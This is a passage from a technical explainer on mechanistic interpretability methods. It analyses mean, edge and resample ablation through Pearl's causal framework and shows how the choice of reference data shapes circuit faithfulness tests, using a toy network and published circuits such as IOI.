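where $v_A$ is the sender's activation and $\mu_A$ its replacement value. An edge with $w = 1$ is intact and one with $w = 0$ is fully cut. Training could therefore adjust the weights gradually, and at the end they rounded each to 0 or 1.

With zero as the replacement value, the method cut 12 edges, and the average toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts fell from about 0.45 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. With averages as replacement values, it cut 84 edges and the score fell to 0.28. The model's loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better, went from 4.26 to 4.28 with zeros and to 4.18 with averages. So cutting a few edges can change one behaviour and leave general performance almost intact. But Li and colleagues compared their method with forms of fine-tuning, so we don't know from this experiment whether ablating a few whole heads would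 have done worse.

Edge ablation is more precise than node ablation but more complicated to run. With node ablation, all later components can share one residual stream, because a frozen node contributes the same constant to each of their inputs. With edge ablation, two heads in the same layer may need different versions of the stream, one containing the sender's real output and the other its average. GPT-2 small can require 445 separate sums, counting three inputs for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the logits.

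If $h_3$ fed two later nodes, we could be more specific still and cut the route from $h_2$ through $h_3$ to only one of them. This would require two copies of $h_3$, one computed with the real $h_2$ and one with its average. Miller and colleagues call this branch ablation and leave it out of their experiments because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, a route can pass through any one of twelve heads or none in each attention block, and either through or around each MLP block. Even if we ignore token positions, that makes $26^{12}$ routes from the embedding to the logits, or about 95 quadrillion.

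### What the formula for C(x) leaves out

Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a set of nodes and a set of edges, $C = (V, E)$, with complement $\overline{C} = (\overline{V}, \overline{E})$. Their formula for $C(x)$, given earlier, fixes every node $v \in \overline{V}$ at its average. At least one text copy of the paper ends the formula with $v \in V$, without the bar, which may be a misprint or an error from converting the paper to text. The bar is clearly intended, because the surrounding sentences describe ablating $\overline{V}$ and retaining the computation of all the other nodes.

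We can also check the bar by taking the whole model as the circuit, in which case $C(x)$ should equal $M(x)$. With the bar, it does, because there is nothing to ablate. Without the bar, we would freeze every node, and the input could affect the output only through components that aren't nodes. In the toy network with $\{h_1, h_3\}$ as the circuit, omitting the bar would freeze these two nodes and let $h_2$ run. The outputs would be 0.25, 1.25, 0.25 and 1.25, which describe what $h_2$ can do without the circuit.

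A more serious problem is that the formula overwrites only nodes, although the complement contains both nodes and edges. Two circuits with the same nodes but different edges therefore have the same $C(x)$ on every input. For example, one circuit has all three nodes of the toy network but lacks the edge from $h_2$ to $h_3$. No node lies outside this circuit, so the formula changes nothing and gives 0, 1, 0 and 2, the same as the full network. Actually cutting the edge gives 0, 1, 0 and 1, so $C(x)$ doesn't reflect the loss of a connection the circuit needs.

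This affects how we should interpret Arora and colleagues' experiment on edges, because they write that they evaluate circuits in the same way throughout, including in the edge-based tests. On the agreement benchmark, they gave each pair among their top 1,000 neurons a score,

$$\text{flow}(s \to t) = \frac{\text{attr}(s \to t)}{v_t(x)} \cdot \text{attr}(t).$$

Here $\text{attr}(s \to t)$ estimates how much of the target neuron's activation comes from the source neuron. Dividing it by the activation $v_t(x)$ gives the source's share of that activation. Multiplying this share by $\text{attr}(t)$, which estimates how much the target contributes to the model's output, gives the part of that contribution that passes along the edge.

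They kept the edges with the largest scores and dropped the rest. They also removed any neuron that had lost all of its incoming edges or all of its outgoing edges. (This rule comes from the caption to their results. A sentence in the main text reverses it, which would remove neurons that had lost no edges.) They then ran the remaining circuit and measured its faithfulness, which is roughly the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit preserves.

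The best of three scoring methods reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues give this as 10% of the candidates, but it is 20% of the 500,000 possible edges mentioned earlier. Counting each pair of neurons twice, once in each direction, would give 10%, although an edge can only run forwards.

Under the definition as written, the experiment shows that the neurons left after pruning preserve most of the behaviour. It doesn't show that the other 90% of the edges are unnecessary, because the dropped edges between surviving neurons stay active during the run. Pruning may not have removed many neurons by that point, since it removes a neuron only when that neuron has no incoming edges or no outgoing edges left. If all 1,000 neurons were still in the circuit, each would have about 100 incoming edges on average.

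The comparison between scoring methods has a similar weakness. Arora and colleagues compare the methods at equal numbers of edges, but a method whose top edges are spread over more neurons keeps more neurons running. It could score higher for that reason, even if it ranked the edges no better.

Cutting the edges themselves would be harder here than in GPT-2 small. Arora and colleagues count an influence as direct when it doesn't pass through another MLP neuron, but it may pass through attention heads, and must do so when the two neurons are at different token positions. We can't always remove an edge by subtracting the sender's activation from the receiver's input, because some of the influence may be in what the heads add to the residual stream. To cut it, we would have to recompute those heads with the sender at its average and use the result only for that receiver.

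## What does the do-operator assert here?

The $do$ in the formula for $C(x)$ comes from computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical notation for causes. We could describe mean ablation without it, as a program that overwrites some activations. Using $do$, we assert that $C(x)$ is what the model would output on $x$ if we replaced some of its equations and left the others alone. This differs from a statement about what the model does on ordinary inputs, and the difference affects what we can conclude from a circuit that passes its test.

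### The network as a set of equations

Pearl (2014) defines a structural causal model as background variables that get their values from outside the model, variables that the model explains, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. In a neural network, the background variables are the input, the explained variables are the nodes, the functions are the steps of the forward pass, and the distribution describes which inputs we test. For the toy network, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the background variables, and the functions are the equations for $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ and $y$.

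We have to treat these equations as assignments from right to left. As arithmetic, $y = h_3 + h_2$ is equivalent to $h_3 = y - h_2$, but only the first describes the network, because overwriting $y$ does not change $h_3$.

The model is deterministic because the input determines the value of every node. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore leaves out the probabilities when it describes networks this way. It also derives the arrows from the equations. One node is a parent of another if changing only the first changes the second for at least one setting of the remaining variables. For example, $h_1$ is a parent of $h_3$ because changing $h_1$ changes $h_3$ when $h_2$ is 1, even though it doesn't when $h_2$ is 0.

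We can only intervene on variables that the causal model contains, so our choice of nodes determines which interventions we can state. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case, the "trivial causal model", in which the whole network is the equation for a single hidden variable.

The operation $do(v = c)$ removes the equation for $v$ and puts $v = c$ in its place. All the other equations stay as they were. Pearl calls the result a "mutilated" model. After $do(h_2 = 0.5)$, the toy network is

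$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = 0.5, \qquad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(2h_1 + 2h_2 - 3), \qquad y = h_3 + h_2.$$

The arrow from $x_2$ to $h_2$ is gone, because $h_2$ no longer depends on the input. The arrows from $h_2$ to $h_3$ and $y$ remain, so $h_3$ and $y$ would both change if we chose a different constant. Cutting those two arrows instead and feeding 0.5 directly into $h_3$ and $y$ would give the same output.

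To compute $C(x)$, we replace the equations of all the nodes in the complement with constants at once. We don't have to specify an order, because interventions that fix different variables commute, as Geiger and colleagues note. Afterwards, no ablated node depends on the input, the circuit or another ablated node. The remaining equations form a smaller system in which the complement appears only as those constants.

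We can't find the effect of a joint intervention by adding the effects of single ones. On input 11, $do(h_1 = 0.5)$ lowers the toy network's output from 2 to 1, and $do(h_2 = 0.5)$ lowers it from 2 to 0.5. Doing both also gives 0.5, so the joint drop is 1.5, while the single drops add up to 2.5. Each intervention alone is enough to switch off $h_3$, so adding the drops counts that loss twice. When causes are redundant, single ablations instead understate the joint effect. Scores for individual nodes can suggest a circuit, but we still have to run the circuit to find $C(x)$.

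### Setting a value is different from observing it

When we apply $do(v = c)$, we force $v$ to equal $c$ on every input, whereas conditioning on $v = c$ restricts us to the inputs on which $v$ already equals $c$. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, give the example of ice cream sales and crime. Sales might help us predict crime, perhaps because both rise in hot weather, but common sense suggests that changing sales would not change the crime rate.

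In the toy network, $h_3$ is 1 only on input 11. If we observe $h_3 = 1$, we can infer that $y = 2$. But under $do(h_3 = 1)$ the last equation becomes $y = 1 + h_2$, which equals $1 + x_2$. The output is then 1 on inputs 00 and 10, and 2 on inputs 01 and 11. With all four inputs equally likely,

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid h_3 = 1] = 2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(h_3 = 1)] = 1.5.$$

The averages differ because observing $h_3 = 1$ tells us that $x_2$ is 1, and setting $h_3$ to 1 tells us nothing about $x_2$.

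For $h_2$, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid h_2 = 1]$ and $\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(h_2 = 1)]$ are both 1.5, because $h_2$ depends only on $x_2$, which is independent of $x_1$. If our test data contained only the inputs 00 and 11, these expectations would differ. Observing $h_2 = 1$ would then imply that $x_1 = 1$, so $y$ would be 2. Setting $h_2$ to 1 would still give $y = 1$ on input 00 and $y = 2$ on input 11.

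Language data is full of such correlations, so a node's activation can track the right answer without contributing to it. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about probes. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but doesn't guarantee that the model uses it.

A second difference, which matters more for mean ablation, is that we can set variables to values they never take. The average of $h_2$ is 0.5, but $h_2$ is always 0 or 1. We can't condition on $h_2 = 0.5$ because no input produces it, but $do(h_2 = 0.5)$ is well defined, since we only need to put 0.5 into the remaining equations. The same applies to combinations of values. $h_2$ is sometimes 0 and $h_3$ is sometimes 1, but never on the same input. We can still set both and find that $y = 1$.

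*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the reachable activation space as the set of joint activations that inputs from a given domain can produce, with a partial version for the complement alone. If the complement is $h_2$, the partial reachable space is $\{0, 1\}$. An average of reachable values may itself be unreachable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the example of points on a circle, whose mean lies at the centre. When the complement contains thousands of neurons, it is very unlikely that any input sets all of them to their averages at once, so $C(x)$ usually describes a state that the model never enters without intervention. The equations still give an output for that state, so whether the mean is a poor replacement value is a separate question.

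### Exact interventions

Most research on causal inference deals with systems whose equations nobody knows. A doctor who wants to know what a drug does can't list every cause of a patient's recovery or observe the same patient at the same moment with and without the drug. Much of the theory is about the assumptions that let researchers estimate causal effects anyway.

Language models don't have these problems. The weights give us every equation, and nothing outside the model affects the logits once we have fixed the input. We can overwrite one activation without directly changing any other, and rerun the same input as often as we like. Geiger and colleagues write that we can measure and manipulate the variables of neural networks "with perfect precision and accuracy", unlike those of weather, brains and economies. When we run a circuit, we compute the result of the intervention instead of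 estimating it. The only statistical uncertainty comes from testing a sample of inputs.

Geiger and colleagues observe that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since we can explain everything it does in terms of vectors, weights and activation functions. But these facts are too detailed to help anyone understand the model. The hard part is choosing variables and interventions whose results people can understand.

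### Controlled and natural direct effects

Lieberum and colleagues' distinction between total and direct effects also applies to whole circuits. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl illustrates the distinction with a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis but also reduces it by preventing pregnancies. To find the pill's direct effect, we would compare women who take it with women who don't, holding pregnancy, the intermediate variable, fixed.

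For a circuit, the input is the cause, the output is the outcome, and the nodes of the complement are the intermediate variables. We can make this precise by substituting the circuit's equations into the equation for the output. With $h_1$ and $h_3$ in the circuit and $h_2$ outside it, the toy network becomes

$$h_2 = x_2, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2h_2 - 3) + h_2.$$

Now $x_1$ affects $y$ directly, and $x_2$ affects it only through $h_2$. A direct effect in this sense travels along every route that avoids the ablated nodes, including routes through the circuit and through parts of the model that nobody defined as nodes, such as the MLP blocks in the IOI experiment.

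$C(x)$ alone is not an effect, because an effect is a difference between two outcomes. If we run the circuit on two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the difference

$$C(x) - C(x')$$

is what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. It measures how much the output changes when we change the input from $x'$ to $x$ and hold the complement at the same constants throughout. For subject-verb agreement, $x'$ could be "The key to the cabinet" and $x$ "The keys to the cabinet". With the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" as the output, the effect tells us how far the subject's number shifts the partial model's preference. If the stored averages happen to favour "is" by the same amount in both runs, this bias cancels. It would not cancel if we compared $C(x)$ with $M(x)$, because that comparison keeps the input the same and changes the complement.

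We could hold the complement at other values. One natural choice is the set of values it takes on $x'$, which gives the natural direct effect,

$$M\big(x;\ do(v = v(x'))\ \text{for } v \in \overline{V}\big) - M(x').$$

The second term needs no intervention, since the complement already has these values when the full model runs on $x'$. The first term is a run with counterfactual ablation, which takes its replacement values from a matched variant of the input.

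In the toy network, the two effects differ for the change from 01 to 11. With $h_2$ fixed at its average of 0.5, the output is 0.5 on both inputs, so the controlled direct effect is 0. But on input 01, $h_2$ is 1. If we hold it there and change $x_1$ from 0 to 1, $h_3$ switches on and the output rises from 1 to 2, so the natural direct effect is 1. If we hold $h_2$ at some $c$ between 0 and 1, the controlled direct effect of this change is $\text{ReLU}(2c - 1)$, which is 0 until $c$ reaches 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1 at $c = 1$.

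This would not happen in a linear network. If $h_3$ were $2h_1 + 2h_2 - 3$ without the ReLU, changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 would raise the output by 2 whatever value we held $h_2$ at. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) points out that the distinction did not arise in earlier work on direct effects because that work used linear models. Robins and Sander Greenland formalised the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", and Pearl later gave it its current name.

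Pearl explains the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when receiving a treatment that works only with aspirin. If we treat the patient but keep aspirin at its untreated level of zero, the treatment does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If we prescribe a fixed dose of aspirin and then compare treatment with no treatment, the treatment works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. In the toy example, the controlled effect is the one that is zero. Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive because the experimenter sets the aspirin level, and the natural effect descriptive because it uses the level the patient would have had without treatment. In this sense, mean ablation is prescriptive and counterfactual ablation is descriptive.

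For patients, the natural effect is much harder to measure. We would need to know how much aspirin each treated person would have taken without the treatment, and we can't test the same person under both conditions. Pearl works out the extra assumptions needed to estimate the average effect from data. For a language model, we can run $x'$, store the activations of the complement, and insert them into a run on $x$.

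Pearl shows that in linear models the total effect is the sum of two parts, one that passes through the complement and one that doesn't, but that this isn't true in general. Suppose we change the toy network's input from 00 to 11, which raises the output from 0 to 2. The natural direct effect is 0, because $h_3$ can't switch on while $h_2$ stays at 0. For the natural indirect effect, we keep the input at 00 but give $h_2$ the value it has on 11, which raises the output to 1. The two effects add up to 1, not 2. The remaining 1 comes from $h_3$, which switches on only when both the input and $h_2$ change, so we can't attribute it to either route alone.

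### Effects along particular edges

The formula for $C(x)$ ignores missing edges, because fixing a variable can't block one of its arrows and leave the others open. To get around this, Pearl chooses a set of arrows to keep and rewrites each variable's equation. Inputs that arrive along a kept arrow have their current values, and the other inputs have the values they would have had under the reference input $x'$. A path-specific effect is the effect of changing $x'$ to $x$ in this modified model.

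This is edge ablation with counterfactual replacement values, and the choice of value also affects the result here. Suppose we cut only the edge from $h_2$ to $h_3$ and change the input from 01 to 11. If $h_3$ receives the average of 0.5 along the cut edge, the output is 1 on both inputs, so the effect is 0. If it receives 1, the value of $h_2$ on input 01, the output rises from 1 to 2.

Pearl also shows that some path-specific effects can't be estimated from data alone, even when no hidden factor influences several variables at once. In his example, $X$ affects $Z$, both of them affect $W$, and $Z$ and $W$ affect $Y$. Observations don't determine how much of $X$'s effect on $Y$ follows the path $X \to Z \to W \to Y$. If the same four variables were nodes in a neural network, we could compute the effect along that path by running the modified equations.

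### Random values for the complement

Resample ablation takes the complement's activations from another input $d$. For a fixed $d$, this is an ordinary $do$-intervention with constants. If we draw $d$ at random many times and average the outputs, this is a stochastic intervention, in which each ablated node receives a random value that doesn't depend on $x$. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) defines direct effects for such interventions, with the intermediate variable drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses. The natural direct effect is the special case in which the researcher chooses the variable's distribution under the baseline input.

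For the toy circuit of $h_1$ and $h_3$, resampling sets $h_2$ to 0 half the time and to 1 half the time.

| How we set $h_2$ | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Randomly 0 or 1 (average output) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0.5 (mean ablation) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With randomly resampled values, the circuit's average output depends on $x_1$, but under mean ablation it doesn't depend on the input. For the change from 01 to 11, the effect under resampling is 0.5, which is the average of the controlled direct effects with $h_2$ at 0 and at 1. The effect with $h_2$ at its average is 0. Mean ablation averages the activations before they go through the rest of the network, while resampling averages the outputs afterwards. The two methods give the same result in a linear network but may differ in a nonlinear one.

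If the complement has several nodes, we also have to decide whether their values all come from the same $d$. Suppose both $h_2$ and $h_3$ are outside the circuit. If we draw a separate input for each, we will sometimes set $h_2$ to 0 and $h_3$ to 1, a combination that no input produces. If we use a single $d$ for both, we always set them to values that some input produces together.

### A circuit claim as a model with three variables

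We have used causal language to describe the intervention, and Geiger and colleagues also use it to describe the claim that the intervention tests. Their theory of causal abstraction is about when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. It requires a way to translate both states and interventions from the detailed model to the simple one. The simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed model if intervening on the detailed model and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model.

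To describe the test of a circuit, they use a simple model with only three variables. $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the output, and $Z$ is a switch that is 0 when the network runs normally and 1 when we have ablated every connection outside the circuit. Both $X$ and $Z$ have arrows into $Y$, whose equation is

$$Y = \begin{cases} M(X) & \text{if } Z = 0, \\ B(X) & \text{if } Z = 1. \end{cases}$$

$B$ is the behaviour the circuit is supposed to carry out, and is defined only on task inputs. On other inputs, $Y$ takes a special "undefined" value when $Z = 1$. Ablating the complement in the network corresponds to $do(Z = 1)$ in the simple model. According to Geiger and colleagues, the simple model is an exact transformation of the network if and only if the circuit preserves $B$.

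For example, mean-ablating the edge from $h_2$ to $h_3$ changes the toy network's output only on input 11. If $B$ consists of the full network's outputs on 00, 01 and 10, the circuit without that edge preserves it. If $B$ also covers 11, the circuit fails, although we have changed nothing in the network. (We are comparing only outputs here. In the formal definition, the translation detects the ablation by checking whether the nodes that lost an input still have their normal values. On the first three inputs $h_3$ is 0 with or without the edge, so the translation would miss the cut.)

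This account usefully makes us state $B$, including the inputs it covers, as part of the claim. It also handles missing edges. Geiger and colleagues define a general kind of intervention that takes a node's old equation and returns a new one, so we can replace some of the equation's inputs with constants and leave the rest unchanged.

Real circuits rarely match the full model exactly, so the account also has a graded version. We choose a measure of similarity between the two models' outputs, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, to summarise the results. Geiger and colleagues list the logit difference among the measures that fit this scheme. A faithfulness score therefore depends on these choices as well as on the circuit.

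The three-variable model also shows that the test examines little of how the circuit works internally. $Z$ has only two values, and no variable represents anything inside the circuit. If the 26 heads in the IOI circuit produced the same logits by a different procedure, the three-variable model would be the same. Testing Wang and colleagues' claim that certain heads carry the position of the repeated name requires a simple model with a variable for that position, and an intervention that changes it.

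In the toy network, someone might claim that $h_3$ represents whether both inputs are 1. The corresponding simple model has a variable $A$ that is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, with $y = A + x_2$. To test the claim, we take the value of $h_3$ on input 11, which is 1, and insert it into a run on input 00. The simple model predicts $1 + 0 = 1$, and the network also outputs 1. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The formula for $C(x)$ never includes one on a circuit node, because those nodes compute their own values.

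### Sufficient under stated conditions

If $C(x)$ is close to $M(x)$ on the inputs we test, we can conclude that the equations we kept are sufficient for the behaviour on those inputs when the complement's nodes are fixed at the constants we chose. In *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), Pearl stresses that all causal claims are conditional. In medicine, many of the conditions are assumptions that nobody can fully check, but for a circuit we can write them down: the choice of nodes, the replacement values, the test inputs and the measure of performance.

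A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, if another part of the model can also produce it. To test whether the model needs the circuit, we ablate the circuit and run the rest of the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* writes this intervention as $do(S \leftarrow 0)$, where $S$ is the circuit and 0 is the replacement value. The notation is easy to confuse with $C(x)$, which keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. An empty $S$ leaves the model untouched, while an empty circuit in $C(x)$ means that every node is ablated.

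Sufficiency with one set of constants also doesn't imply sufficiency with another. If the complement made no difference to the behaviour, any replacement values should work, including values partway between the original activation and the average. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses similar reasoning against methods that find a subnetwork by learning which parts to switch off. It argues that these subnetworks are very unlikely to survive adversarial ablation, which searches for damaging settings, such as switching the unwanted parts off only partially. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but the toy network shows how it could come true. With $h_2$ at 1, the circuit of $h_1$ and $h_3$ preserves the full network's difference of 1 between inputs 01 and 11. It preserves half of that difference with $h_2$ at 0.75 and none with $h_2$ at 0.5, although the equations for $h_1$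 and $h_3$ are the same each time.

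## Over which data is the average taken?

The toy circuit of $h_1$ and $h_3$ could distinguish input 11 from 01 with $h_2$ held at 1, but not with $h_2$ held at 0.5. The value 0.5 is the average of $h_2$ over all four inputs, and 1 is its average over only 01 and 11. The same circuit can therefore pass or fail on the same two test inputs, depending on the reference distribution.

The second average works because $x_2$ is 1 on both reference inputs. With $h_2$ held at 1, the circuit only has to respond to $x_1$. With the first average, the circuit would also have to supply $x_2$, and none of its nodes can. Wang and colleagues state the general rule that mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference distribution and preserves information that is constant in it.

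To see why, we can split a node's activation on a reference input $d$ into two parts,

$$v(d) = \mu + \delta(d), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \mathcal{D}}[v(d)],$$

where $\delta(d)$ averages to zero. Mean ablation on an input $x$ replaces $\mu + \delta(x)$ with $\mu$. Anything that is the same on every reference input is part of $\mu$ and survives. Anything that varies leaves only its average level behind. For example, if a coordinate is 1 when a sentence repeats a name and 0 otherwise, and 30% of the reference sentences repeat a name, the ablated coordinate is 0.3 on every input.

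### Why not average over the task's own sentences?

Wang and colleagues decided against averaging over IOI sentences, the obvious reference data for the IOI task, because every IOI sentence repeats a name and the average would preserve that information. Detecting the repetition is part of what their circuit is supposed to explain. The circuit includes Duplicate Token Heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has already occurred. If we left these heads out of the circuit and fixed them at their average over IOI sentences, their output would still carry that signal, and the smaller circuit could pass the test without any heads that detect repetition.

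The average might contain even more information, depending on the order of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name comes second, but in other IOI sentences it comes first. If the reference data contained both orders equally often, the average would indicate that some name is repeated, but not which one. If every reference sentence had the same order as our example, the average would also contain the position of the name to discard. The S-Inhibition Heads use that position to steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John", so the circuit could pass the test with very little contribution from the heads before the S-Inhibition Heads.

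Wang and colleagues instead averaged over what they call the ABC distribution, which consists of sentences generated from the same templates but with three unrelated names. An example from Miller and colleagues is "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, so the sentence has no single correct completion, but we only need the activations. The grammar is the same as in the IOI sentences, and some name is still a sensible next word.

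Suppose, for example, that a node outside the circuit has three coordinates at the last token. The first is 1 if a name should come next and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the sentence repeats a name and 0 otherwise. The third is 1 if the answer is "Mary", −1 if it is "John", and 0 otherwise. If the two answers are equally common in our IOI sentences, the replacement values might be as follows.

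| Source of the replacement value | A name comes next | A name is repeated | Mary or John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over IOI sentences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over ABC sentences | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over general text | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit has to supply any information that the behaviour depends on and the averages lack. With averages over IOI prompts, the circuit only has to identify which name is the answer. With averages over ABC prompts, it also has to detect that a name is repeated. With averages over general text, it may have to determine that a name should come next.

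However, the ABC average also preserves the absence of a repeated name, because no ABC sentence repeats one. If the second coordinate were −1 instead of 0 when there is no repetition, its ABC average would be −1. The nodes outside the circuit would then signal that all the names are different, and the circuit would have to overcome this signal as well as produce its own.

### One average per template

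The same token position can hold a name in one template and an article in another, so averaging over both would mix a head's activations on names and articles and represent neither template well. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged each head's activations at each position only over sentences from the same template, to keep the grammatical information constant.

The replacement values then depend on the input. If $t(x)$ is the template of sentence $x$, and $\mathcal{D}_{t(x)}$ contains the ABC sentences made from that template, the partial model is

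$$C(x) = M\big(x;\ do(v = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \mathcal{D}_{t(x)}}[v(d)])\ \text{for } v \in \overline{V}\big).$$

The complement is the same for every sentence from a given template but changes between templates, so the ablated heads still carry information about which template the input came from, including where the names are. The names occupy the same positions in every ABC sentence from a template, so if a head outside the circuit marks those positions, its average will mark them too. Finding the names is the first step of the simple procedure for the task, and the test can't show that the 26 heads do it without help.

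Template averages also limit which sentences we can run the circuit on. If a sentence fits none of the fifteen templates, we have no average to insert and would have to choose new reference data to define $C(x)$.

### Averaging over the training data

Gao and colleagues use a much broader reference distribution. They fix each deleted node at its average activation over all the Python code they trained their small transformers on.

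A circuit tested this way has to supply much of what the task prompts have in common. In the string-closing task, for example, every prompt contains an open string and stops where a closing quotation mark belongs. An average over those prompts would preserve any signal that a string is about to end. Most positions in Python code aren't at the end of a string, so an average over Python code in general would mostly remove this signal.

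Some information is constant even across the full training data. The models were trained only on Python, so the average preserves whatever distinguishes Python from other text. Individual nodes can also be nearly constant. In the circuit for closing strings, the attention head finds the opening quotation mark with a query that hardly depends on the input. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at a constant value across the whole training distribution. The model's average loss per token rose by only 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Mean ablation should barely change the value of such a node, so a circuit could leave the node out and still rely on its value.

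The right choice depends on the purpose. Someone studying how a model decides between two kinds of quotation mark may not care about the nodes that recognise Python or detect that a string is open, and a narrow reference distribution keeps those nodes out of the circuit. A circuit meant to account for the whole prediction needs a broad distribution.

### What a matched pair of prompts can hide

Gao and colleagues give an example in which the choice of reference data would hide part of an algorithm. In their set_or_string task, a program first assigns a variable either a set or a string, as in `current = set()` or `current = ""`. When the variable appears again later, the model should continue with `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string. The prompts come in pairs that use the same variable name and differ only in the value first assigned to it. The name changes from pair to pair.

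To solve the task, the model needs the variable's name as well as its type. Gao and colleagues studied a version in which the variable is always called `current`, and they believe the model solves it in two steps. An attention head in layer 4 first copies the name into the position of `set()` or `""`. When the variable appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that position and copies the type from it to the end of the prompt.

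Suppose we ablate a node that carries only the name, and take its replacement value from the other prompt in the pair. Both prompts use the same name, so the node keeps the value it already had and works as before. Gao and colleagues conclude that this method will completely miss the part of the circuit that copies the variable name. In early experiments, they found it substantially easier to get good scores this way, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection.

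They present this as an advantage of mean ablation over replacement from a matched prompt, but it depends on which data they average over. Averaging over just the two prompts in a pair would also preserve the name. Averaging over many set_or_string pairs would remove it, because the names differ between pairs. In the version where every variable is called `current`, even averaging over thousands of task prompts would preserve the name. Averaging over all the training code removes it in both versions.

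The agreement task has the same structure. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" differ only in the number of the subject. If we take replacement values from the matched sentence, the nodes outside the circuit can still carry the information that the sentence is about keys and that a cabinet follows. This is reasonable if we only want to know how the model handles number, but it becomes a problem if we then describe the circuit as everything the model needs to choose the verb.

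### Positions and prompt lengths

Averaging a node's output separately at each token position preserves what is typical of that position, while a single average over all positions removes it. Suppose that on every reference input, a head's output has size 10 at the last of sixteen tokens and 0 at the others. Its position-specific averages equal its original values, so ablating the head with them changes nothing. Its overall average is 0.625, and using that value at every position would remove most of the output at the last token and add a small output at the other fifteen.

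When prompts differ in length, what counts as constant depends on how we align them. Naganna and colleagues count positions back from the last token, which preserves what is typical of the position where the model gives its answer. Counting from the first token would instead preserve what is typical of the beginning of a prompt.

We also have to decide which prompts to group together. In a test of arithmetic, averaging over many pairs of numbers removes information about the specific numbers. If we average only over additions, the nodes outside the circuit can still indicate that the task is to add. If we average over all four operations, the circuit has to supply the operation too. Similarly, an average over word problems alone preserves information about the format, which we can remove by including equations and code in the average.

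### How many examples, and which ones?

Narrower groups leave fewer examples for each average. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used around seven ABC sentences per template. With fifteen templates, that makes about 105 sentences, but each average uses only about seven. Seven ABC sentences contain at most 21 different names, so the average activation of a head that copies names would still contain traces of those names.

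The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so going from seven sentences to 100 would cut it to about a quarter. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness score rises steadily as the ABC dataset grows. This may be because the leftover traces of names disturb the heads in the circuit, and a larger sample disturbs them less.

Averaging over the test sentences causes a separate problem. Suppose a node outside the circuit adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of the right name in each of seven test sentences, and no two sentences share a name. If we replace the node's activation with its average over these sentences, a seventh of each sentence's own contribution remains, and the other six sentences add nothing for or against its two names. Assuming the node's effect on the logits is linear, the ablated node would still add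 about 0.43 in favour of the right name in every sentence. The replacement value is the same for all seven inputs, so it can't distinguish between them, but it can still raise the score. With 1,000 sentences, the remaining contribution would be only 0.003.

Wang and colleagues largely avoid this, because ABC sentences contain the answers to the test sentences only by coincidence. Naganna and colleagues avoid it by averaging over data outside the evaluation set. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds circuits on 1,000 prompts and tests them on 200 others. That prevents researchers from choosing nodes that only suit the test prompts, but it doesn't settle which data to average over.

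### The reference data of the neuron circuits

Arora and colleagues use $\mathcal{D}$ both for the dataset that supplies the averages in the formula for $C(x)$ and, in the formulas for their scores, for the data on which they evaluate the circuit. Taken literally, this means that they averaged over the test sentences. But $\mathcal{D}$ also appears in their formula for ranking neurons, which they applied to training data, so the letter can't stand for one dataset throughout.

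For each of the four sentence structures, the paper used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and 40 held-out pairs to evaluate the circuit. The main text doesn't specify which of these sets the averages were computed over, or whether they included both sentences in each pair. The reference distribution is therefore undefined, although the formula appears to state it.

For these sentences, the choice between training and test data probably matters less than the balance between singular and plural. If the averages include both the singular and the plural sentence from each pair, a neuron that is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones averages exactly 0, and the test sentences' contributions to the average cancel out. If the averages include only the first sentence from each pair, and 24 of those 40 sentences have plural subjects, the neuron averages 0.2. The nodes outside the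 circuit would then shift the prediction towards the plural verb on every input.

Both sets also follow the same sentence structures, so most of what is constant in one is constant in the other. Whichever set the averages come from, the roughly one hundred neurons don't have to compute that the sentence needs a verb. They might have to if the averages came from general text.

### Does the ablation determine the task?

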